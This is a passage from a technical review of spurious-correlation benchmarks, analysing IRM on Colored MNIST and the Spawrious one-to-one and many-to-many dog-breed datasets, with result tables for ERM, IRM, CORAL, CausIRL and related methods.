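where 0.6 and 0.8 are the correlations between colour and label. In the pooled data the two slopes cancel, so ERM has no reason to change the rule. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they cannot cancel. The best shape rule predicts ±0.5 and has a slope of zero in both environments.

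The penalty on the colour rule is small, though, at 2 × 0.07² or about 0.01, and its summed loss is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule. λ therefore has to exceed about 25 before the shape rule has the lower total of loss and penalty. The original experiments, with a neural network and a different loss, used a far larger λ. *Fishr* (2021) gives it as about 91,257, found by a random search over 50 trials and applied after a warm-up period.

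### Results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks and averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any general rule could reach on these data, so the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels. It predicts mainly from colour and scores far below chance on the test. IRM comes within about six points of the greyscale model, which cannot use colour. IRM's accuracy still drops four points from training to test, which suggests that it used colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few pictures with extreme scores to estimate the small differences between environments.

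### Which data choose the settings

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) criticize this comparison in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* because Arjovsky and colleagues picked IRM's settings to maximize the lowest accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues ran both methods with 100 random settings. IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage did not come just from tuning. But when they picked the best IRM model using only the training environments, its test loss was notably higher than that of a model that always outputs zero.

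*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite, shows how large the effect on accuracy can be. When settings were chosen using held-out images from the training environments, ERM scored 10.0% on the reversed environment and IRM scored 10.1%. All nine algorithms scored between 10.0% and 10.5%, about what a rule using only colour gets. Training on one environment and validating on the other did not help, as ERM and IRM both scored 10.0%.

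By construction, colour predicts the label 85% of the time in any validation set drawn from the training environments, and shape 75%, so choosing by accuracy means rejecting a model that has learned the shape perfectly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* therefore shows that validation accuracy cannot identify the runs in which IRM finds the shape, not that IRM cannot find it. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) found a similar problem with a newer method. Models with similar risk in the training environments, between about 0.35 and 0.42, varied widely in their risk in the reversed environment, and many had a risk there of only 0.22 to 0.30.

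Other selection rules can do better without test data. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) replaces validation accuracy with a different objective, which consistently picked better Colored MNIST models across 12 algorithms. *GRIT* (2025) keeps the original probabilities but validates on pictures with p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At p = 0.3, colour is right only 70% of the time, so selecting models by the worst of the three scores would favour shape, although selecting by their average would still favour colour. Adding the pictures with p = 0.3 requires knowing which feature is the cue.

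### How many environments are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model with several core features and several cues, all normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. If the pictures are a linear function of these features, there must be more environments than cues for IRM to find the best predictor that ignores the cues. Otherwise, some combination of cues can look invariant. For example, if one cue becomes stronger from one environment to the next and another becomes weaker by the same amount, their sum is equally reliable in both environments. A classifier that uses this sum satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than one that uses only core features, so IRM selects it.

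Photographs have many possible cues, and researchers rarely have more than a handful of environments. Colored MNIST is a more favourable case, with two environments and only one cue. Kamath and colleagues confirm that two environments suffice in a simplified version with one bit for shape and one for colour, where any two different values of p determine which predictors are invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their linear theorem required a number of environments that grows with the size of the model. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Success on Colored MNIST gives that view limited support, since its cue is a single bit.

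For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the cues on nearly all the training data but behaves like ERM on inputs far from that data. Its penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of cues, so IRMv1 hardly penalizes it. When the cues reverse at test, its accuracy is close to zero. They prove that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. The result also has little relevance to Colored MNIST, where the test uses the same two colours as the training data, so there is no unfamiliar region in which the predictor could switch to behaving like ERM. As Kamath and colleagues note, the construction relies on environments that barely overlap.

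### When the penalty misses the colour

Kamath and colleagues found a different flaw, which more environments do not cure. In their two-bit version, IRMv1 with a very large λ gives the right answer for the original probabilities. They then lowered the label noise to 10% and set p to 0.2 and 0.25 in training, so that shape became the better predictor. These are the losses:

| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, very large λ | Always predicting 0 |
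|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, p = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, p = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, p = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does because its penalty depends on only one number per environment, the slope. The IRMv1 solution predicts about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to label 1, and 0.29 when only shape does. In both training environments, the higher value is slightly too high and the lower one too low, and the two errors cancel exactly in the slope. The exact constraint applies to each value separately, so it would rule out this solution. Adding any number of environments with p below 0.28 leaves the solution unchanged.

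The failure is milder than it looks in the table. The shape determines the yes-or-no answers of all three trained predictors, which differ only in confidence, so each would be 90% accurate on the reversed test. A benchmark that reports accuracy, as Colored MNIST does, would not show the problem. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

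Their last objection concerns finite samples. When they shifted the probabilities in a three-environment version by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the only predictor that satisfied the linear constraint was the one that always outputs zero. λ must therefore be large enough to exclude colour but not so large that it excludes everything, and they knew of no principled way to choose it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like this collapse in practice. On two variants of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with one way of applying the penalty had a training and test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that always gives each class a probability of one half. With a modified penalty, the test loss on the noisier variant was about 0.65, compared with 1.44 for ERM and 0.58 for an oracle.

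### Later work on varying the cue

Several later papers examine how much the environments have to differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that if the link between cue and label does not vary, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. They argue that a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. On their version of Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with no difference in p to 84% with a difference of 0.8, but ERM's rose nearly as much, from 54% to 76%. At that difference, colour predicts opposite labels in the two environments, so ERM gains little from using it even when the data are pooled. The scores are also not comparable with those of 2019. A greyscale model reached 93% in one of their experiments, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test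 labels were flipped, as they were in 2019.

IRM's performance also depends on what varies between environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours and mixed them 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the labels had no colours in common, each colour pointed to the same label in both environments, so IRM's invariance criterion would not rule colour out.

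Other methods replace the environment labels with a different source of information. *GRIT* supplies 256 pairs of pictures that show the same digit in both colours, as direct evidence that colour should not matter. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) presents the training data as one long sequence in which the link between colour and label changes halfway through. It learns features that prevent a shift-detection program from detecting this change. The resulting network gave a red and a green copy of the same digit almost identical representations.

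Discarding whatever varies can also be a mistake. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a variant in which colour does affect the label, by an amount that differs between environments. A classifier that ignores colour then loses useful information. The original benchmark cannot measure this loss, because it was designed to favour models that ignore colour.

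IRM has a weaker record outside such constructed tasks. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study on natural text in which IRM improved little on ERM, and notes that IRM's performance depends on sample size and on how common and how strong the cue is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on text, but with training sets built so that the strength of the cue varies, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with colour. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) defends the principle, which he helped to introduce, but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. One reason he gives is that a class label provides only a few bits per example, which leaves the invariant mechanism badly underdetermined. Another is that the exact objective is hard to compute, so researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1.

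## Spawrious one-to-one: four dog breeds, each with its own background

In Spawrious, as in Colored MNIST, each class has its own cue in training and the test swaps the cues. But the pictures are much more complex, showing bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six kinds of landscape, all made by an image generator. Lynch and colleagues released the benchmark in 2023 and presented it at an ICLR workshop in 2025. Three of its six challenges are one-to-one and three are many-to-many.

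### Six requirements

Lynch and colleagues began with a list of what a better benchmark should have:

1. Photo-realistic images, because cartoons and artificially corrupted pictures suit some network architectures badly, which can distort a comparison of algorithms.
2. More than two classes, so that fewer correct answers come from luck.
3. Classes that look alike, with a lot of variety inside each class.
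4. Detailed backgrounds instead of plain or missing ones.
5. Several training environments.
6. Several levels of difficulty, so that researchers can judge whether a costly algorithm is worth the extra computation.

Waterbirds and CelebA fail the second and fifth requirements. Colored MNIST has two environments, but its coloured digits are not photo-realistic and have no detailed background. Lynch and colleagues chose dogs for Spawrious because breeds are harder for classifiers to tell apart than unrelated objects. With four breeds, random guessing is correct 25% of the time.

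### How they made the pictures

Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that turns a written description (a prompt) into an image, generated all the pictures. Every prompt follows the same template, with slots for fur colour, breed, pose, location and time of day. The code that Lynch and colleagues released has four options for fur, three for pose and six for time of day (two of the six are "bright sunny day"), which makes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 prompts for each breed in each location. Each of the 24 pairs of breed and location has two separate sets of 3,168 pictures, with 44 per prompt in each set, for a total of 152,064.

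The six locations are desert, jungle, dirt, mountain, snow and beach. Most of the prompts also include some scenery, such as cactuses in the desert, a cabin and a snowball in the snow, and a pier on the beach, where the dog is playing fetch.

Stable Diffusion sometimes left the dog out of the picture. A second model therefore captioned each picture, and the code discarded a batch if any caption in it lacked the word "dog".

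### The one-to-one condition

Let S be the background and C the breed, and pair each breed c_i with one background s_i. Lynch and colleagues define a one-to-one challenge as one with equally many backgrounds and classes in which, for every pair,

corr(S = s_i, C = c_i) > 0 in training

corr(S = s_i, C = c_i) < 0 in the test

Here corr is the correlation between whether a picture has background s_i and whether it shows breed c_i. Colored MNIST meets this condition, but Waterbirds does not because the correlation in its balanced test set is zero.

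The actual training sets add a fifth, neutral background. In the first environment, 97% of each breed's pictures have the breed's own background and 3% have the neutral one. In the second, the shares are 87% and 13%. For each breed, that means 3,072 + 96 pictures in the first environment and 2,756 + 412 in the second. This is the pooled table for the split called Easy, with the test background in the last column:

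| | Desert | Jungle | Dirt | Snow | Beach (neutral) | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 5,828 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 508 | Dirt |
| Dachshund | 0 | 5,828 | 0 | 0 | 508 | Snow |
| Labrador | 0 | 0 | 5,828 | 0 | 508 | Desert |
| Corgi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,828 | 508 | Jungle |

The correlation between each breed and its own background is 0.95 in training and −0.33 in testing. The test value is the lowest possible when each breed and each background makes up a quarter of the pictures.

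A rule that sees only the background is right everywhere except on the beach, where it has to pick one of four equally common breeds. Its accuracy on the pooled training data is

(4 × 5,828 + 508) / 25,344 = 94.0%

The uncertainty about the breed is 2 bits before anyone sees the background. Afterwards it is still 2 bits on the beach, which accounts for 8.0% of the pictures, and zero everywhere else:

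I(S;C) = 2 − 0.080 × 2 = 1.84 bits

The cue-only accuracy is close to the 95% on Waterbirds, but always giving the same answer scores 77% on Waterbirds and 25% on Spawrious. The background is therefore much more informative in Spawrious.

### What the three tests do to the background rule

In the Easy test, every dog stands on a background that belonged to another breed in training. The cue-only rule calls the bulldogs labradors and the labradors bulldogs, mixes up the other two breeds in the same way, and scores zero. The other two splits have the same numbers in their training tables but different backgrounds:

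| | Medium, training | Medium, test | Hard, training | Hard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Mountain | Jungle | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Beach | Dirt | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Beach | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Jungle | Snow | Desert | Jungle |
| Neutral | Desert | – | Beach | – |

The rule also scores zero on Hard, where each breed takes over the background of the next in a circle.

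Medium differs slightly because its test set shows corgis in snow, a background that appears nowhere in its training set, so the training data do not determine how a rule based only on background would classify them. The rule gets the other three breeds wrong, so its total score is zero if it never answers "corgi" for snow, 25% if it always does, and about 6% if it guesses. A quarter of the Medium test therefore measures how a classifier handles a new background rather than a misleading one. Medium also falls slightly short of the formal condition because the bulldogs' training background, mountain, never appears in the test set and so has no correlation with any breed there.

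### Neutral examples but no counterexamples

In the Easy training set, no breed appears on a background assigned to another breed. Bulldogs, for example, never appear on dirt, snow or jungle ground. Spawrious therefore has no counterexamples to reweight, whereas Waterbirds has 240 and Colored MNIST has thousands.

Even ERM can reduce its training error by learning what the breeds look like, because a classifier that uses only the background gets three-quarters of the beach pictures in the training set wrong. But a rule that uses the dog's appearance only on the beach, and the background everywhere else, classifies every training picture correctly. So does a rule that always uses the dog's appearance. No training label distinguishes the two rules, yet on the Easy test the first scores zero and the second scores 100%.

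Lynch and colleagues write that the change from 97% to 87% between the two environments should signal to algorithms such as IRM that the correlation is spurious. This seems to be wrong for IRM. The share of bulldogs that stand in the desert changes, but bulldogs make up 100% of the desert pictures in both environments, and each breed makes up 25% of the beach pictures in both. The background therefore meets IRM's standard, as colour did for the digits whose two labels had no colours in common. GroupDRO, which here treats each environment as one group, has no better chance, because a classifier that uses only the background is 97.75% accurate in the first environment and 90.25% accurate in the second.

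With location labels, one could reweight or subsample the pictures by background, even though Lynch and colleagues rightly call subsampling large classes inapplicable because all breeds are equally common. Giving equal weight to the eight combinations of breed and background that occur in training lowers the accuracy possible from background alone to 62.5%. Training only on the beach pictures lowers it to 25%, the same as guessing, and leaves 2,032 pictures, about nine times as many as balanced subsampling leaves in Waterbirds.

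The neutral background also connects the empty cells to the full ones. Under the assumption of Mahajan and colleagues that class and background contribute separate terms,

bulldog on dirt = bulldog on beach − labrador on beach + labrador on dirt

All three cells on the right contain training pictures, so an algorithm built on this assumption could work out every combination in the Easy and Hard tests, but not the corgi in the snow. Without the beach pictures, it could not use such a sum to work out any of the test combinations.

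### CORAL, MMD-AAE and CausIRL

Three of the six algorithms that Lynch and colleagues tested train the network to produce features with the same distribution in both environments. The three differ in how they measure the distance between the two distributions.

CORAL compares covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the penalty for two datasets A and B as

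(1 / 4d²) × ‖C_A − C_B‖²

where d is the number of features, C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The network minimises this together with the ordinary classification loss. On its own the penalty would be useless, since a network that maps every picture to the same point brings it to zero.

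Sun and Saenko designed CORAL for use when unlabelled pictures from the target setting are available during training. On photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, it raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. In Spawrious, CORAL has no access to the test pictures during training, so it can only align the two training environments with each other. Lynch and colleagues used the version in the DomainBed suite. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) explains that this version drops the factor 1/4d² and adds the difference between the average features.

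MMD-AAE comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning*. Its distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a function k that measures how similar two pictures' features are:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

If the two environments have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable k, the distance detects any difference between the distributions, not just in their means and covariances. The full method, MMD-AAE, also includes an adversarial autoencoder, a second network that helps shape the features. But Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020) lists the method as MMD, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* describes only matching distributions. The scores for MMD-AAE may therefore come from the distance penalty alone.

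Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, introduced CausIRL to avoid computing a distance for every pair of environments. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw the same number of pictures from each environment.
2. Cut each of these batches at a random point. Put the first parts together in one mixture and the remaining parts in another.
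3. Penalise the distance between the features of the two mixtures.

Step 3 can use either of the distances above. With two environments there is only one pair to compare, so CausIRL doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, but it does soften the penalty, because the mixtures differ less than the environments do. If one mixture takes three-quarters of its pictures from the first environment and the other takes three-quarters from the second, their beach shares are 5.5% and 10.5%, compared with 3% and 13% in the environments.

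Aligning features makes sense only if the classes are equally common in all environments, since otherwise the penalty would also act against features that identify the class. Spawrious meets this requirement. The effect on three simple features, each of which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, can be worked out from the percentages in the two environments:

| Feature | Average, first environment | Average, second environment | Squared differences in average and variance, added |
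|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is on the beach | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| The dog is in the desert | 0.2425 | 0.2175 | 0.0008 |
| The dog is a bulldog | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The penalty applies to features that record the background, not to those that record the breed. This gives the alignment methods a signal that IRM lacks, but the signal is weak and mostly concerns the beach, not the backgrounds that mislead the classifier in the test. It also does not prevent the classifier from relying on the background. The mixed rule, which follows the background except on the beach, predicts each breed for a quarter of the pictures in both environments, so the penalty on its output is zero.

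Chevalley and colleagues concede that without further assumptions, there is no theoretical reason why matching the training environments should help in a new one. Matching them too closely can also reduce accuracy. In a small artificial task, their strongest penalty removed all trace of the environment from the features, but accuracy on the target fell to 54.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

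### Results

Lynch and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet. These are the accuracies on the one-to-one tests:

| Method | ResNet-18, Easy | ResNet-18, Medium | ResNet-18, Hard | ResNet-50, Easy | ResNet-50, Medium | ResNet-50, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
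| GroupDRO | 68.7% | 71.9% | 60.9% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| IRM | 71.3% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| CORAL | 83.9% | 74.0% | 72.2% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| CausIRL | 84.2% | 73.5% | 71.2% | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% |
| MMD-AAE | 82.9% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 78.8% | 75.3% | 72.7% |

On Easy and Hard, the background always points to a wrong breed, so a classifier that used only the background would score zero. Every network scores far above that, and its correct answers must come from the dog. Even networks trained with ERM recognise most of the dogs against a misleading background. ERM did far worse on Colored MNIST, but that benchmark deliberately adds label noise, which makes colour a better predictor of the label than the digit's shape, and Spawrious does not.

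With ResNet-18, the three alignment methods beat the other three on every split. CORAL beats ERM by 12 points on Easy, 4 on Medium and 7 on Hard, and with ResNet-50 by 12, 4 and 8. These gaps are much larger than the one *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found on its seven datasets, where CORAL averaged 67.2% and ERM 67.0%. IRM and GroupDRO do about as well as ERM with ResNet-18, as one would expect from the class-by-cue table. With ResNet-50, GroupDRO gains three points on Easy and nearly six on Hard.

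Lynch and colleagues print error margins of ±0.01 to ±0.09 beside these percentages, the widest for ERM on Hard with ResNet-50. The margins are probably fractions, meaning one to nine percentage points, because a few hundredths of a point would be implausibly small for networks trained several times. If so, the 12-point leads are reliable, but most of the differences within each set of three methods are not.

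MMD-AAE is the exception. Moving to the larger network raises CORAL's average over the three splits from 76.7% to 83.5% but lowers MMD-AAE's from 76.5% to 75.6%, level with ERM. Aligning distributions is therefore not enough by itself, at least with the settings a short search finds. A larger or newer network does not always improve ERM's results either. A vision transformer, which has a different design, scored only 68.6% on Medium.

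### How they chose the settings

Lynch and colleagues mostly followed the DomainBed procedure. They chose the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters in 20 random trials with ERM, then used ten more trials to set the parameters specific to each of the other algorithms. In each search, they picked the model with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments. They ran these searches on Easy and reused the chosen values on Medium and Hard.

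*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* notes that this way of choosing a model assumes similar training and test data, which is plainly false when the correlation reverses. On Colored MNIST it ruled out models that had learned the shape. It is less harmful in Spawrious, because a model that always classifies by the dog gets 100% of the held-out pictures right, while one that uses only the background gets 94%. The procedure still cannot distinguish the first model from one that classifies by the dog only in beach pictures. Since all methods reached 98–99% on data like the training data, their scores also gave little basis for choosing between them.

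### Do the errors follow the background?

A drop from 98% to 72% could have several causes, so Lynch and colleagues examined ERM's errors. On Hard, the most frequent error was classifying dachshunds as labradors. The Hard test shows dachshunds in the snow, which was the labradors' background in training. ERM also misclassified bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds, the breed shown on mountains in training.

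Reliance on the background would produce these errors, but a count over all four breeds would be stronger evidence. If the background had no influence and the breeds were all equally easy to confuse, about a third of the errors would match the background by chance. Some breeds are easier to confuse than others, though, so a frequent error in one split may partly reflect a resemblance between two breeds. Comparing the same breed across splits would help separate the two effects, because on Easy the snow points to "corgi" instead of "labrador".

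### Objections to the pictures

The caption filter checks for a dog but not for its breed or location, so if Stable Diffusion drew a labrador when the prompt said "bulldog", the picture stayed in the dataset as a bulldog. The 98–99% accuracy on data like the training data is weak evidence that the breeds can be told apart, since the background reveals the label on 92% of those pictures even if the dog is wrong. The beach pictures are better evidence because their background doesn't reveal the label. Even a classifier that got every other picture right would need to get at least 75% of the beach pictures right to reach 98% overall, and 87% to reach 99%, while guessing would get 25%. So the breeds on the beach are mostly distinguishable, whether or not the labels are correct.

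The Easy test gives a second check. CORAL with ResNet-50 classified 89.7% of its pictures correctly even though every background was misleading, so at most about 10% of them can be unrecognizable. ERM scored 77.5% on the same pictures with the same network, and unrecognizable pictures cannot explain that 12-point gap. The best scores on Medium and Hard are about 80%, so up to about 20% of those pictures could be unrecognizable.

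Lynch and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on every breed in every location, a control that Kirichenko and colleagues ran for Waterbirds. Stable Diffusion may draw a corgi less faithfully in the jungle than in the snow, and this control would show how much of the drop comes from such differences and how much from the correlation.

The pictures are also synthetic, and real photographs may give different results. The prompts include phrases such as "cinematic lighting" and "masterpiece", which don't describe a typical dog photograph, and a fixed prop like a cactus may be easier to learn than the variety of real deserts. But a generator can put any breed in any setting in equal numbers. It would be hard to find 3,168 real photographs of corgis in a jungle, and Waterbirds uses birds pasted onto scenes to get the same control.

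Every prompt also includes the phrase "close up", so the dogs probably fill much of the frame. Fatima and colleagues (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that most pretrained models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Spawrious may therefore underestimate how much the same networks would rely on the background in ordinary pictures. Pretraining may also raise the scores, because ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so the networks had useful features for breeds before they were trained on Spawrious.

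### Objections to the difficulty levels

Lynch and colleagues found the Medium and Hard splits in a random search of 20 trials and assigned the difficulty levels based on how well ERM did. They don't explain why one split is harder than another. The class-by-cue table doesn't explain it either, because all three splits have the same cue-only accuracy (94%) and the same mutual information. The difference must come from which backgrounds are paired with which breeds.

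Choosing splits because ERM fails on them is unfair to ERM. Some of its low scores in the search are bad luck, so it would look worse on the chosen splits than it really is. But this bias cannot explain the main result. Lynch and colleagues had settled on Easy in early experiments, before the search, and CORAL's lead over ERM is largest there. They also tuned the algorithms on Easy, which may have helped CORAL a little.

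The levels' difficulty labels match ERM's results better than those of other algorithms. With ResNet-50, both CausIRL and GroupDRO score higher on Hard than on Medium.

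## Spawrious many-to-many: cues shared by pairs of classes

In the one-to-one half of Spawrious, each misleading background appears with a single breed in training. The other three challenges use the same four breeds, six landscapes and generated pictures, but each background appears with two breeds. For example, a dirt background may narrow the choice to a bulldog or a dachshund, but a classifier has to look at the dog to decide which.

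### The many-to-many condition

Lynch and colleagues divide the breeds into two sets, C₁ and C₂, and the backgrounds into two sets, S₁ and S₂. For both j = 1 and j = 2, a many-to-many challenge has to satisfy

corr(S ∈ S_j, C ∈ C_j) = 1 in training

corr(S ∈ S_j, C ∈ C_j) = −1 in the test

The correlation is between whether a picture's background belongs to S_j and whether the dog's breed belongs to C_j. A value of 1 means the two always agree, so the breeds in C₁ appear only on backgrounds from S₁. A value of −1 means they always disagree. The migrating animals in the first section fit this condition because the two pairs of species swap places between summer and winter.

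The many-to-many condition allows no exceptions, whereas the one-to-one condition requires only a positive correlation in training and a negative one in the test. The many-to-many condition does not specify how breeds and backgrounds combine within a set, but Lynch and colleagues add that each breed appears equally often with both of its backgrounds.

### The published splits and the released code

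Each challenge has two training environments, with 3,168 pictures of every breed in each. The paper gives these backgrounds for Easy and Hard:

| | Easy, first environment | Easy, second environment | Easy, test | Hard, first environment | Hard, second environment | Hard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Dirt | Jungle | Snow and beach | Beach | Snow | Desert and mountain |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Dirt | Snow and beach | Beach | Snow | Desert and mountain |
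| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Dirt and jungle | Mountain | Desert | Beach and snow |
| Corgi | Beach | Snow | Dirt and jungle | Mountain | Desert | Beach and snow |

In Easy, each breed has one background per environment, and the two breeds in a pair swap backgrounds between environments. Medium works the same way, with desert and mountain for bulldogs and dachshunds, and dirt and jungle for labradors and corgis. In Hard, both breeds in a pair share one background in the first environment and a different one in the second.

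The code that Lynch and colleagues released does not match this. In the code, the breeds of a pair swap backgrounds in all three challenges, and the difficulty names belong to different sets of backgrounds:

| Bulldogs and dachshunds | Labradors and corgis | Name in the paper | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach | Easy | Hard |
| Desert, mountain | Dirt, jungle | Medium | Easy |
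| Beach, snow | Mountain, desert | Hard | Medium |

An example in the paper supports the code's version of the Hard split. It is a Hard test image of a bulldog in the snow, which ERM classified as a labrador. The paper's table puts bulldogs in the snow during Hard training, so this image could be in the Hard test only under the code's version. The published Hard scores are therefore probably for the split that the paper's table calls Easy. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) builds its Hard splits exactly as the code does, so its results are also for the code's version. The scores below use each paper's own split names.

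### What the pooled data allow a classifier to learn

Pooling the two environments gives the same pattern in every version of the three challenges. With the backgrounds of the paper's Easy split, the table is:

| | Dirt | Jungle | Snow | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 3,168 | 3,168 | 0 | 0 |
| Dachshund | 3,168 | 3,168 | 0 | 0 |
| Labrador | 0 | 0 | 3,168 | 3,168 |
| Corgi | 0 | 0 | 3,168 | 3,168 |

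The calculations that follow are derivations from this table, not results that Lynch and colleagues report. Each background leaves two equally likely breeds, so the cue-only accuracy is

(4 × 3,168) / 25,344 = 50%

Seeing the background reduces the uncertainty about the breed from 2 bits to 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. By both measures, the cue is weaker than in the one-to-one challenges, where the figures were 94% and 1.84 bits.

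To get more than half of the training pictures right, a classifier has to look at the dog to tell bulldogs from dachshunds and labradors from corgis. But it can still use the background to choose the pair, and the dog's appearance to choose the breed within that pair. This pair-then-breed rule classifies every training picture correctly. It scores zero on the test because every background now appears with the other pair, so the rule labels a bulldog in the snow as a labrador or a corgi.

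A rule that uses only the dog also fits the training data perfectly, so the training labels don't distinguish the two rules, as in the one-to-one challenges. The dog-only rule scores 100% in the test. The beach pictures in one-to-one Easy and Hard show all four breeds against the same background, so a classifier has to learn how a bulldog differs from a labrador. In the many-to-many data, however, a bulldog and a labrador never share a background, so a classifier can reach zero training error without learning any visible difference between the two dogs, even though the test depends on that difference.

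In another respect, the many-to-many data are more demanding, because a classifier needs the dog's appearance for every picture. A one-to-one classifier needs it only for the neutral pictures, which are 8% of the training set. The tables therefore don't make it obvious which design should produce better features for recognising dogs.

The many-to-many design also gives a better check on the generated pictures. Lynch and colleagues report 98–99% accuracy for all methods on new data like the training data. If a share u of the dogs were unrecognisable and the classifier guessed between the two breeds in the pair, it would misclassify a share u/2 of the images, so u can be at most about 4%. The three challenges together cover all 24 combinations of breed and background in training. Badly drawn dogs therefore explain little of the low test scores, unless the generator blurs the difference between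 breeds of opposite pairs, such as bulldogs and labradors.

### No counterexamples to reweight

All the occupied cells in the pooled table are the same size, so weighting the groups equally or cutting each one to the size of the smallest changes nothing. No other weighting helps either, because the link between pairs of classes and sets of backgrounds stays perfect as long as the off-diagonal blocks are empty. But in the one-to-one challenges, weighting the neutral pictures more heavily could lower the cue-only accuracy from 94% to 62.5%.

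Additive extrapolation, the approach of Mahajan and colleagues, fails here as well. To work out a bulldog in the snow, one would write

bulldog in snow = bulldog on dirt − labrador on dirt + labrador in snow

but the training set has no labradors on dirt. Every alternative sum runs into the same gap, because no breed and no background connects the two blocks of the table. The method would need at least one combination from the empty blocks, or a neutral background.

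On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy can fall sharply when the counterexamples are removed. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% with the full training set to 27.6% without the two small groups. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a milder fall for ERM, from 64.9% to 46.4%. In the same paper, Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to individual pictures that are hard for a deliberately biased network, fell from 79.1% to 61.5% but stayed 15 points ahead of ERM. Weighting individual pictures can therefore still help in a dataset where weighting groups cannot, perhaps because some backgrounds are less typical than others.

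For Spawrious, the clearest evidence comes from a similar method, Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the pictures that a first network got wrong. Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, list its average accuracy on all six challenges with a ResNet-50:

| Method | One-to-one, Easy | One-to-one, Medium | One-to-one, Hard | Many-to-many, Easy | Many-to-many, Medium | Many-to-many, Hard |
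|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.2% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 79.2% | 60.6% | 57.6% |

Its average gain over ERM is 13 points in the one-to-one challenges and less than one point in the many-to-many challenges. We would expect this difference from the tables. A first network that relies on the background will misclassify many one-to-one pictures with the neutral background, which are the useful ones to emphasise. In the many-to-many data, a network that chooses the pair by background makes mistakes only within the pair, and extra weight on those pictures does not reduce its reliance on the background. The gain of 7.5 points on many-to-many Medium fits this explanation less well, though losses on the other two many-to-many challenges offset most of it.

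### What the environments can expose

Whether the breeds of a pair swap backgrounds or share them affects what an algorithm can learn from each environment:

| | One environment, breeds swap | One environment, breeds share | Both environments pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

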